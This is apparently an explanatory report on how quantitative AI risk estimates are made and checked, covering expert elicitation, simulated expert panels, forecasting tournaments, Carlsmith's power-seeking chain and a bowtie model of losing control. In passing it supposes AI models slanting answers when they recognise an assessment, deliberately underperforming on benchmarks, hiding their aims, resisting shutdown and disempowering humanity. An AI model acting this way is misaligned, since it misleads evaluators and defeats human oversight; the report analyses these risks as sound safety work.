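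The team also checked whether experts were less certain when their estimates were far from the group's. For each expert, it calculated the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's average. A score of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges were always widest where they disagreed most with the group, and 0 would mean no relationship. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues infer that some experts adjusted their ranges sensibly, while others may have been consistently too confident or not confident enough. But the score only compares experts with the group, and the team acknowledges that the whole group could be far from the truth. An expert who knew something the other eight did not would be right to give a narrow range far from the average, but would get a low score.

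A few answers look like mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. On one factor, another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

One person can dominate the average of a panel of nine. Suppose eight experts' estimates imply damage of $20 million a year and the ninth's imply $400 million. The average is $62 million with the ninth expert and $20 million without. SaferAI's result is similarly skewed, with the average of the human experts' distribution above the range that contains the middle half of the simulated values. With almost no extra effort, the team could test how much the result depends on individuals by repeatedly drawing nine experts at random from the panel, allowing repeats, and recalculating the total each time. This would not correct for who agreed to take part, however. People willing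 to spend weeks on a study of AI-assisted crime may expect more such crime than the 34 who did not join.

An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), put the same question to two panels. If attackers had a 25% chance of developing working malware without AI, what would their chance be with AI at each of five levels of ability? Both panels gave higher estimates for more capable AI, but one panel's estimates were consistently lower. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that the average gap was 16.6 percentage points. If one panel says 50% and the other 33%, the difference on this step alone makes the expected damage about one and a half times as high under the first panel's estimate.

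### How moderate differences multiply

SaferAI also had Claude answer the ransomware questions using five expert profiles. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. When the team ran both sets of estimates through the full model, the human experts' estimates produced a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

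The table shows how this can happen, using invented figures for two teams.

| Factor | First team | Second team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 180 | 100 | 1.8 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 12 | 1.7 |
| Chance of success | 9% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $200,000 | 2.0 |
| Expected damage per year | $130 million | $14 million | 9.0 |

The first team's estimate is higher on every factor, though never more than double the second team's, and these differences multiply to make its total nine times as large. If the second team had been higher on the chance of success and the damage, by the same ratios, both totals would have been $43 million, and anyone comparing only the totals would have thought the teams agreed. A comparison of two assessments should therefore go factor by factor.

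### A question with two readings

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The simulated panels' estimates were again close to the human experts' for probabilities but diverged for the numbers of attackers and attempts. The panels also estimated lower ransom damage with AI than without it, which made little sense.

The models' written reasoning showed the cause. The information sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 among those who do. The question was about the payment, but four of the five profiles on each model multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every level of AI ability. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human median but rose to 1.7 times that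 figure at the highest level.

The misreading lowers the starting figure by exactly 70%, which is also the largest gap SaferAI found between its simulated experts and the human ones. The same ambiguity may have caused both, although the match could be a coincidence. The ammonia teams had a similar problem with the phrase "catastrophic rupture". In both cases, some of the apparent disagreement about the risk came from different readings of the question.

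Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much the invented profiles matter. In the first round, two profiles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, and the same profile played by two different models differed by 4.8. After the profiles had seen a summary of each other's answers, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. Five profiles on one model are therefore more like one expert asked five times than a panel of five experts. Their close agreement is weak evidence of certainty, and a second team could get a noticeably different answer just by choosing another company's model.

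Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyberattack study, so this check was not fully independent. It still found a fault that rerunning the original calculation would have missed.

### Using AI to estimate AI risk

Jackson and colleagues worry that using language models to produce the estimates is circular, because these models are built in the same way as the ones under assessment. A language model's estimates may be wrong about what current AI can do, since much of its training data describes older systems. A more capable model might also recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers.

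The people who write the instructions can also bias the answers unintentionally. In its prompt, SaferAI asked Claude to account for the errors that AI tools make, which it wrote "make failure MORE likely". The instruction is reasonable, but it pushes the estimates down, and Claude did predict less uplift than the human experts. Rerunning the questions without that line would show how much it affects the estimates.

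The best reply to the worry about competence is that AI now does about as well as skilled people in forecasting contests. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question on the forecasting site Metaculus. A gap that small could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. According to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters on the institute's benchmark. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, so newer models might do better.

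But the good result depends on knowing which AI systems are best, since a team of all 274 systems on Metaculus trailed the professionals by 12 points. People know which are best because the contest questions get resolved, which never happens with a question about how an imaginary AI model would change ransom payments. Good forecasts of ordinary events also don't show that a model's answers about dangers from AI would be candid.

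Lorenz and Fritz came closer to a direct test by hiding some AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks and having simulated experts predict them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4 to 6 percentage points on average, whereas guessing the average of the other agents' scores would have been off by 12 to 20. Their stated ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark scores, but it doesn't show whether they can predict crime.

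Two open-weight models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well as the commercial ones. This helps reproducibility because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and run it again years later. Using models from several developers would also make it less likely that one model's bias determines the result, although models trained on much the same text will share some of their mistakes.

### A reviewer and three false estimates

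SaferAI relied on human reviewers to catch bad numbers. Its evidence that such reviews work is a small test in which the team planted three false estimates among twelve and a reviewer disputed all three.

The team, which had already raised one estimate from 50% to 85%, also raised the attackers' estimated chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%. The reviewer called this "a little high, too". The team cut the attackers' estimated chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%. The reviewer replied that collecting the data was unlikely to be much of an obstacle, because an attacker who gets about 60% of it can often still extort the victim.

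The test is too small to show that the reviews work. It had only one reviewer, and he knew that some values might be false, which a reviewer would not normally expect. Murray and colleagues published his comments on the three altered estimates but not on the other nine, and someone who objected to all twelve would also have caught all three. Even a reviewer who raised no false alarms but spotted only 37% of false estimates would catch three out of three about 5% of the time.

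A more convincing test would use perhaps ten reviewers and many more estimates, make smaller changes without warning the reviewers, and count false alarms as well as correct detections. It would still test only whether reviewers notice altered numbers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who receive a finished model may shift their judgements towards it. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would be more expensive but much closer to a real second assessment.

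### What outsiders need

A second team needs the same version of the AI system and the same tools as the first team. If the first team tested the system with its safeguards switched off, the second must be able to do so too. It also needs the prompts, the data, the experts' individual answers and the assumptions behind the risk model. It must be free to publish a result that the developer dislikes.

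SaferAI's study does fairly well on this list. Lorenz and Fritz could compare their simulated panels with SaferAI's human experts because SaferAI had released each expert's estimates and reasons. They found few other studies that release this information.

Assessments done inside AI companies are much harder to repeat. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, argues that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could form their own view on the difficult judgements and more easily spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies. METR itself falls a little short of this. Its August 2026 report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face described the methods but omitted the prompts and code, so readers could weigh the evidence but not rerun the analysis.

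In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information relevant to safety is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the company lets evaluators see it and report their conclusions. The update also says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

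METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how far this access helps outsiders. It examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

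This is better than silent redaction, because readers know what kind of evidence is missing. It is still nearly the opposite of what Cotra recommends, since readers get the judgement without most of the evidence for it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another careful team could therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material, and outside readers can't tell whether it would have.

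A second team with the same access could check the result without revealing any more secrets. Anthropic already works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with several more. It could give two of them the same question about the same model, keep them apart until both had finished, and let them publish both answers and explain any difference. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are useful, but a reviewer who starts from the company's report could be drawn towards its conclusions. A separate assessment would mainly require staff time and the use of scarce evaluators.

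### Several models side by side

Jackson and colleagues report an emerging consensus among their workshop's participants that the field should expect to need several risk models, and that this is an advantage. A model built for judging whether a system has crossed a risk threshold may be poor for comparing safeguards. Researchers can also check a result by comparing models built on different assumptions. Agreement should raise confidence in the result, and disagreement can show which assumption matters most.

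Two teams' results are comparable only if their models estimate the same quantity. If one team counts AI's effect on every attack and another counts only the additional attempts, they could appear to disagree about the risk when they have only defined it differently.

Two models can also give different totals and still support the same action. Suppose one model puts the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks at $50 million and another at $900 million. In the first, faster software updates would prevent 40% of the damage, stricter checks on AI users 25% and staff training 10%. In the second, the figures are 55%, 30% and 5%. If the three measures cost about the same, a government that can afford only one should choose faster updates under either model. But if the government had set a limit of $100 million in damage a year, it would not know whether the risk was acceptable. Jackson and colleagues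 suggest using cautious, upper-end estimates to enforce such limits, and think rougher estimates can be good enough for choosing between safeguards.

They also suggest averaging the models' results, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to the models that have predicted best, because they learn every day what the weather was. Models of AI catastrophes have no such record, so the weights would have to come from judgement. A plain average of the two totals above would be $475 million, a figure neither model supports. Publishing both totals and explaining why they differ would be more useful.

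Agreement between risk models is much weaker evidence if they share their inputs. Two teams could build very different models and still rely on Cybench scores and the same security company's damage figures. If the AI model under assessment had deliberately done badly on Cybench, both teams would underestimate the risk, and their agreement would make the error more convincing. It would be better for one team to use benchmarks and the other to use incident records or trials with volunteers, so that a single bad source could not distort both estimates.

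## Can a probability for an unprecedented catastrophe be proved wrong?

Teams that agree can still be wrong, and the usual way to find out is to compare their estimate with what happens. That works for the hospital's overdoses, but it is much harder for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 10% a year, another puts it at 1%, and ten years pass without one. Both thought a catastrophe was unlikely in any given year, so neither was obviously wrong.

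### Rejection rules

An outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%, since any probability in between allows the event to happen or not. Repeated trials can't prove such a probability wrong either, because even a fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, first published in German in 1934, that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation. Probabilities were a problem for this view, because physics is full of them and no finite set of results strictly contradicts them. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat extremely improbable results as if the theory ruled them out, provided that the results are reproducible. A probability is then falsifiable only because scientists have adopted this rule.

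Statisticians already had rules for rejecting a hypothesis, and in 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to choose a good one. Before seeing the data, the statistician picks a set of outcomes that would be improbable if the hypothesis were true but much more probable if a rival hypothesis were true. If one of those outcomes occurs, she rejects the hypothesis. If the set has a total probability of 5% under the hypothesis, she will reject a true hypothesis one time in twenty.

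Under a 5% rule, the forecast of 10% a year fails after 29 years without a catastrophe, because $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05. The forecast of 1% a year would still pass after 298 such years, in line with the rule of three. A catastrophe within the first five years would count against the lower forecast, which gives that outcome a 4.9% chance. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, nobody will be left to apply the rule, so experience can only count against the higher forecast.

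We can also ask how strongly the evidence favours one forecast over the other. After ten quiet years the answer is

$$\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.90^{10}} = \frac{0.904}{0.349} \approx 2.6$$

or 2.6 to 1 in favour of 1% a year. Someone who began undecided between the two should now be 72% confident in the lower forecast. It would take 32 quiet years to reach 20 to 1. If the rival forecasts are 1% and 0.1% a year, ten quiet years favour the lower one by only 1.09 to 1.

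Even these ratios hold only if the risk is the same every year. Many people who worry about AI expect the danger to arrive only with much more capable systems. If a forecaster places all of the risk after 2040, the years without a catastrophe before then are no evidence against her forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

One way round this is to check the forecaster's record on other events. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events, about five should happen. If 40 do, her low probabilities deserve little trust, including those for events that nobody can check yet.

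The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a large test of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts alone and in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) gives the median forecasts for all causes together, and a later post by the institute gives those for AI.

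| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers paid bonuses partly for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Their success may reflect good judgement, or only an understanding of their fellow participants.

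Neither group persuaded the other much, though they had four months and a financial incentive to do so. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those forecasters sincerely thought that AI will become dangerous only after it passes some level of ability.

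The numbers may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples of rare events. An employee of the institute thought that the wording affected the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. He may be right, but even a hundredth of the effect on the public would matter.

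### What the short-term forecasts showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, but not on AI, where both groups had expected slower progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

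| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. That is stronger evidence than ten years without a catastrophe would provide for choosing between estimates of 1% and 10% a year. Multiplying all four ratios gives 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the four results are independent. They are not, because they all reflect the same surprise about the speed of AI progress.

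Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that individual participants failed to beat either of two simple assumptions, that nothing will change or that the current trend will continue. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but it didn't beat the assumption that the trend will continue.

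The most important finding for catastrophe forecasts is that participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. Accuracy may still be relevant to long-term judgement, because the short-term questions were poorly suited to separating the forecasters most worried about AI from those least worried. The two groups largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, and when two people give the same probability, no outcome can favour either of them.

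A question helps to settle the dispute only if the two sides answer it differently and their views on catastrophe depend on the answer. The next group of questions closes in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he has, but the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 if he hasn't.

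Knowing when AGI will arrive would leave most of the disagreement unresolved, because the superforecasters and AI experts also disagree about what powerful AI would do. In a follow-up question, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. It rose to 1%, a third of the AI experts' original figure, when they assumed that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070.

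### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

A forecast is easier to examine if its author breaks it into steps. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the possibility that humans lose control to AI systems by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. He gave each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones hold. The last column, calculated from his figures, shows the chance of catastrophe once that step has come true.

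| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far | Chance of catastrophe from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to make than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
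| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that skip one of the steps.

Carlsmith's chain of probabilities is an improvement on a single figure of 5%, because observations can bear on it before any catastrophe. Anyone who accepts his numbers should raise their estimate to 38% if misaligned AI causes a trillion dollars of damage. But on the same numbers, damage on that scale has only a 14% chance of happening by 2070, so the chain would pass the usual test even if none occurred. Carlsmith also acknowledges that his steps are too imprecise for a prediction market. Two people could study the same AI system and disagree about whether the first step has already come true.

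The total is sensitive to the inputs. Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points brings the total to 12%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 1.8%. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". In May 2022, about a year after he made the report public, he raised the central estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which step he had changed his mind about.

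The number of steps can matter too. If people are reluctant to go above 80% for any step, three steps give 51%, six give 26% and twelve give 7%. People may also set the later probabilities too low because they fail to imagine properly that the earlier steps have come true. Carlsmith discusses both biases and replies that a short argument can hide how many things have to happen. He also offers a three-step version, which again comes to about 5%, but he deliberately made his numbers consistent across the versions, so the match is not an independent check.

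### Why more uncertainty can seem to lower the risk

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review his report and give their own probabilities. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* combines these using his six-step chain and reports a median total of 9.15%, with very large differences between reviewers. Some reviewers' totals are missing because they would not accept the six steps.

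The same work explains how replacing each probability with a range can misleadingly make greater uncertainty look like lower risk. As the ranges around Carlsmith's inputs widen, the median result falls from 5% to about 0.75%.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a 50% chance. The probability of catastrophe is then 25%. Now suppose the modeller is unsure whether each step's probability is 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%, and the mean is the right figure for someone who wants a single probability of catastrophe. If the modeller instead assumes that survival requires two things to go right, with the same uncertainty about each, the median chance of survival is 9%, so the median chance of catastrophe is 91%. A modeller who reports only medians can make the risk look low or high by choosing whether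 catastrophe or survival requires a chain of conditions.

The mean stays at 25% only if the two uncertainties are independent. If the two probabilities are equally likely to be both 10% or both 90%, perhaps because both depend on how hard AI is to control, the mean rises to 41%. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* treats Carlsmith's steps as independent in this sense, but notes that they probably are not.

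### A bowtie model of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 uses a bowtie diagram to calculate the chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070. The diagram shows the loss of control in the middle, six threats that could lead to it on the left, and six consequences on the right. Each threat has two or three barriers that might stop it, and the consequences have barriers that might limit them. The chance that a threat gets through is its starting probability multiplied by the failure rate of each of its barriers. For an AI that hides its real aims until it is safe to act on them, this is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%.

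Adding up the six paths gives 12.4%. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a median of 12.8% and a 90% range from 11.3% to 14.4%. The range is narrow largely because the simulation draws 23 inputs independently, so that high values for some cancel low values for others, though the preprint treats the narrowness as a sign of robustness. The table shows results under other assumptions. The second row comes from the preprint's sensitivity analysis, and the last two follow from its published inputs.

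| Assumption | Chance of losing control by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Every input at its central value | 12.4% |
| All six threats at their lowest or highest values | 8.2% or 17.9% |
| Every input at its lowest or highest value | 4.3% or 30% |
| Barriers on each path fail together as often as their rates allow | 38% |

Barriers could easily fail together. Better alignment techniques are a barrier on three of the six paths, so if they don't work, all three become more dangerous. The simulation nevertheless draws the techniques' failure rate separately for each path. The preprint acknowledges that it assumes independence and that failures with a common cause could increase the risk.

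The preprint's inputs are also less solid than "expert-derived" suggests. According to its notes, many of them are inferences, and the cited sources contain no such figures. The notes cite Carlsmith for AI systems resisting shutdown about 65% of the time, but the two 65% estimates in his chain are for whether the systems will be feasible and whether some will cause a trillion dollars of damage. The preprint presents the agreement between its total and earlier expert estimates as reassuring, but it took many of its inputs from the same experts, so agreement was likely whether or not those experts are right.

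The right-hand side contains a plainer mistake. The preprint reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and concludes that mitigation would usually work. But the 1.85 has already been multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Without that factor, the score is about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can happen together. In the model, losing control leads to human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction 23% of the time.

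Readers can find such faults by checking the arithmetic, without waiting for 2070. Waiting would reveal very little, because if humans still control AI by then, that outcome will favour a forecast of 1% over one of 12.8% by only 1.14 to 1.

### Testing the parts of a model

Nobody can test such a model as a whole, so Jackson and colleagues discuss ways to test parts of it. One is backtesting, which compares a model's predictions with past events. It suits common harms such as fraud, and SaferAI's cyberattack models would be natural candidates. But estimates of the damage from attacks vary widely between sources, and public records of software flaws usually don't show whether AI was involved.

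If victims report between 20% and 60% of their losses and the recorded total is $6 million, the true losses are between $10 million and $30 million. In the invented example used earlier, the model predicted losses of $12 million without AI and $29.7 million with it, so the records would be consistent with both predictions. Researchers also could not easily measure a new baseline, because attacks without any help from AI are becoming hard to find.

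The benchmarks behind the cyber models can also become saturated, which worried participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop. A benchmark is saturated when AI systems score so highly on it that it no longer separates them. SaferAI's highest estimates are for an AI model that solves every task in Cybench and BountyBench. Once such a model exists, those estimates will apply to a real system and be easier to check. But the benchmarks can't measure any further improvement, so the estimates would stay the same while attackers' tools got better.

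Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs to see which ones change the result. If a large error in one input hardly matters, researchers can spend their time on the others. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. These checks can show that a model is fragile, but not that it is right. If the bowtie model's probability for every threat were ten times too high, its sensitivity analysis would produce the same percentage changes and the same ranking.

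A trial of one step in an attack can prove the estimate for that step wrong. Suppose a risk model estimates that novices with AI complete the step 50% of the time. If 100 volunteers try it with AI and 30 succeed, the success rate for people like them is probably between 22% and 40%, and the estimate is too high for such people. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the trial with the model's estimate before adding the new data to the model, because a model already updated with the results will automatically match them.

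They also want modellers to keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each and their confidence in it. SaferAI's list would include the assumption that attackers can get round an AI model's safeguards. If monitoring showed that most attackers failed, the modellers would know which number to change. The workshop's participants generally preferred to update models after important new evidence rather than only on a fixed timetable. Frequent updates make a model harder to refute, just as improvements to nuclear plants made the old accident estimates harder to refute. Keeping dated copies of the model would solve this, since outsiders could score each version's predictions.

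### Belief and plausibility

Some of the difficulty may come from asking for a single probability, such as P(doom), slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) illustrates the problem with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die and only one has a star, a reasonable probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you can be sure of only one star in six sides. Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief, meaning the strength of the evidence in favour. You can rule out only two sides, so as many as four could have stars. This 4/6 is the Plausibility, or what remains after removing the evidence against. The gap between the two numbers measures your ignorance.

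For an AI catastrophe, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for it ($C$), evidence against it ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). Lohn then defines

$$\text{Belief} = C, \qquad \text{Plausibility} = C + I, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

Experts with very different states of knowledge can therefore give the same probability. An expert with $C$ = 25%, $N$ = 75% and no ignorance gives a probability of 25%, and so does one with $C$ = 0.1%, $N$ = 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance. A policymaker would probably want to know the level of ignorance as well as the probability.

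Lohn applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a sceptical group at 0.1%. Both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, and differ only over how much evidence there is against catastrophe. He can't tell whether they do, because nobody asked them. Timing also seems to explain part of the gap. When the study asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the groups' medians were 40% and 30%.

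Combining experts' judgments is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another 20%, and both treat the remaining 85% and 80% as evidence against it. They agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards it and scales up the other weights to sum to 1, so the weight on catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71 = 0.042. Lohn also considers experts who have no evidence against catastrophe, and an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30% reliable.

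| What the experts' remaining 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, but experts only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with both experts using the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

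Two experts' statements of 15% and 20% can produce a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on the method used to combine them. Lohn calls this variety an important shortcoming, and says that the right method depends on whether the experts' evidence is independent and why they disagree.

Taken as forecasts, these pairs of numbers are harder to refute than probabilities. If a forecaster gives 100 events a probability of 25% each and 50 of them happen, her forecasts were poor. If she gives each a Belief of 5% and a Plausibility of 60%, the same result seems consistent with her forecasts. Even a frequency outside that range might not refute her, because Lohn warns that the two numbers are not always lower and upper limits on a probability. An expert who claims complete ignorance can never be wrong. A scoring system for probabilities can penalise a forecaster who retreats to vague answers,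 but Lohn doesn't propose one for Belief and Plausibility. He says that accuracy is not the main reason for using them and that they, like probabilities, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable".

As summaries of evidence, though, Belief and Plausibility can be easier to challenge than a single probability. If you turn over another side of the die and it is blank, the Plausibility of a star falls from 4/6 to 3/6. If it has a star, the Belief rises from 1/6 to 2/6. Looking at more sides can never raise the Plausibility or lower the Belief, unless you misread a side earlier. Likewise, if an expert says that strong evidence counts against catastrophe, critics can ask what it is and check it now. They might find that it comes from tests that the AI system had recognised as tests. She would then have to move some of her $N$ to $I$, and everyone could see which claim had failed. With a single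 probability, she could leave the number unchanged and say she had taken the problem into account.

Governments have to act before anyone settles these disputes. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, an OECD post by Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé dated 4 December 2026, describes a guide that recommends building resilience where nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably. This means reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and staying able to adapt. Some of these measures are easy to test. The hospital could switch off its prescription software for a day and count the delays and errors, whatever its managers think about the chance of a catastrophe. The managers would still need at least a rough idea of how likely a long failure is to decide how many such days are worth the disruption.

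## Where do ethical judgements enter a risk assessment?

An assessor who knew the exact probability of every accident an AI system could cause would still have to decide which harms to count, in what unit, over what period, for whom and compared with what. More data would not settle these questions, and the answers can change which of two systems is judged riskier.

### Two systems with the same expected harm

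In an invented example, a country uses one AI system to draft prescriptions for 20 million patients and another to control the floodgates of a dam above a town of 50,000 people. Errors in the prescriptions kill about ten patients a year, one at a time. The dam controller has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a failure that would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is therefore about ten a year for each system.

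| What the assessor reports | Prescriptions | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 10 |
| Yearly risk of death for each person exposed | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 5,000 |
| Deaths in the worst single accident | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected years of life lost a year | 50 | 400 |
| Expected deaths compared with people doing the work | 2 fewer | 5 more |

The fourth row assumes that the patients would otherwise have lived another five years on average and the townspeople another forty. The last row assumes that doctors' own errors would kill 12 patients a year, and that human operators would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of the same dam failure. An assessor who reports only the first row has in effect decided that the other four don't matter.

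Paté-Cornell considers the average insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who fears an extra loss more when losses are already high. One way to account for this is to raise the number of deaths in each accident to a power such as 1.2 before averaging. The dam then scores 63 and the prescriptions still score 10. But someone whose priority is that nobody dies would prefer the dam, which has a 95% chance of killing no one in 50 years. In her view, no risk attitude is right or wrong. The dam controller also needs a risk attitude, because it must sometimes choose between flooding a few fields now and risking a much larger flood later. She argues that an AI system's risk attitude should be explicit and adjustable, so that it can match the responsible person's.

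Averages also don't show who bears the risk. If nine of the ten patients who die each year are among the 200,000 with kidney disease, each person in that group faces a risk of about 1 in 22,000, which is 90 times the average. The patients at least get treatment in return for their risk, while some of the townspeople may not benefit from the dam at all.

The choice of period raises the question of how much future deaths count. An economist who discounts at 3% a year would count a death in 50 years as less than a quarter of a death today. In *On the Moral and Intellectual Bankruptcy of Risk Analysis*, Howard asks whether the suffering of the living should count for more than that of future generations. He thinks most people would give future generations some weight, but that including too many of them makes present concerns vanish from the calculation.

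Companies also have to choose which harms to count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, so it would exclude the ten deaths from prescriptions even if they were certain. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February 2026 revision also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without explaining why. They suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to be catastrophic. That may be reasonable, but the judgement depends on how bad a harm must be to count as catastrophic.

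### How much evidence is enough?

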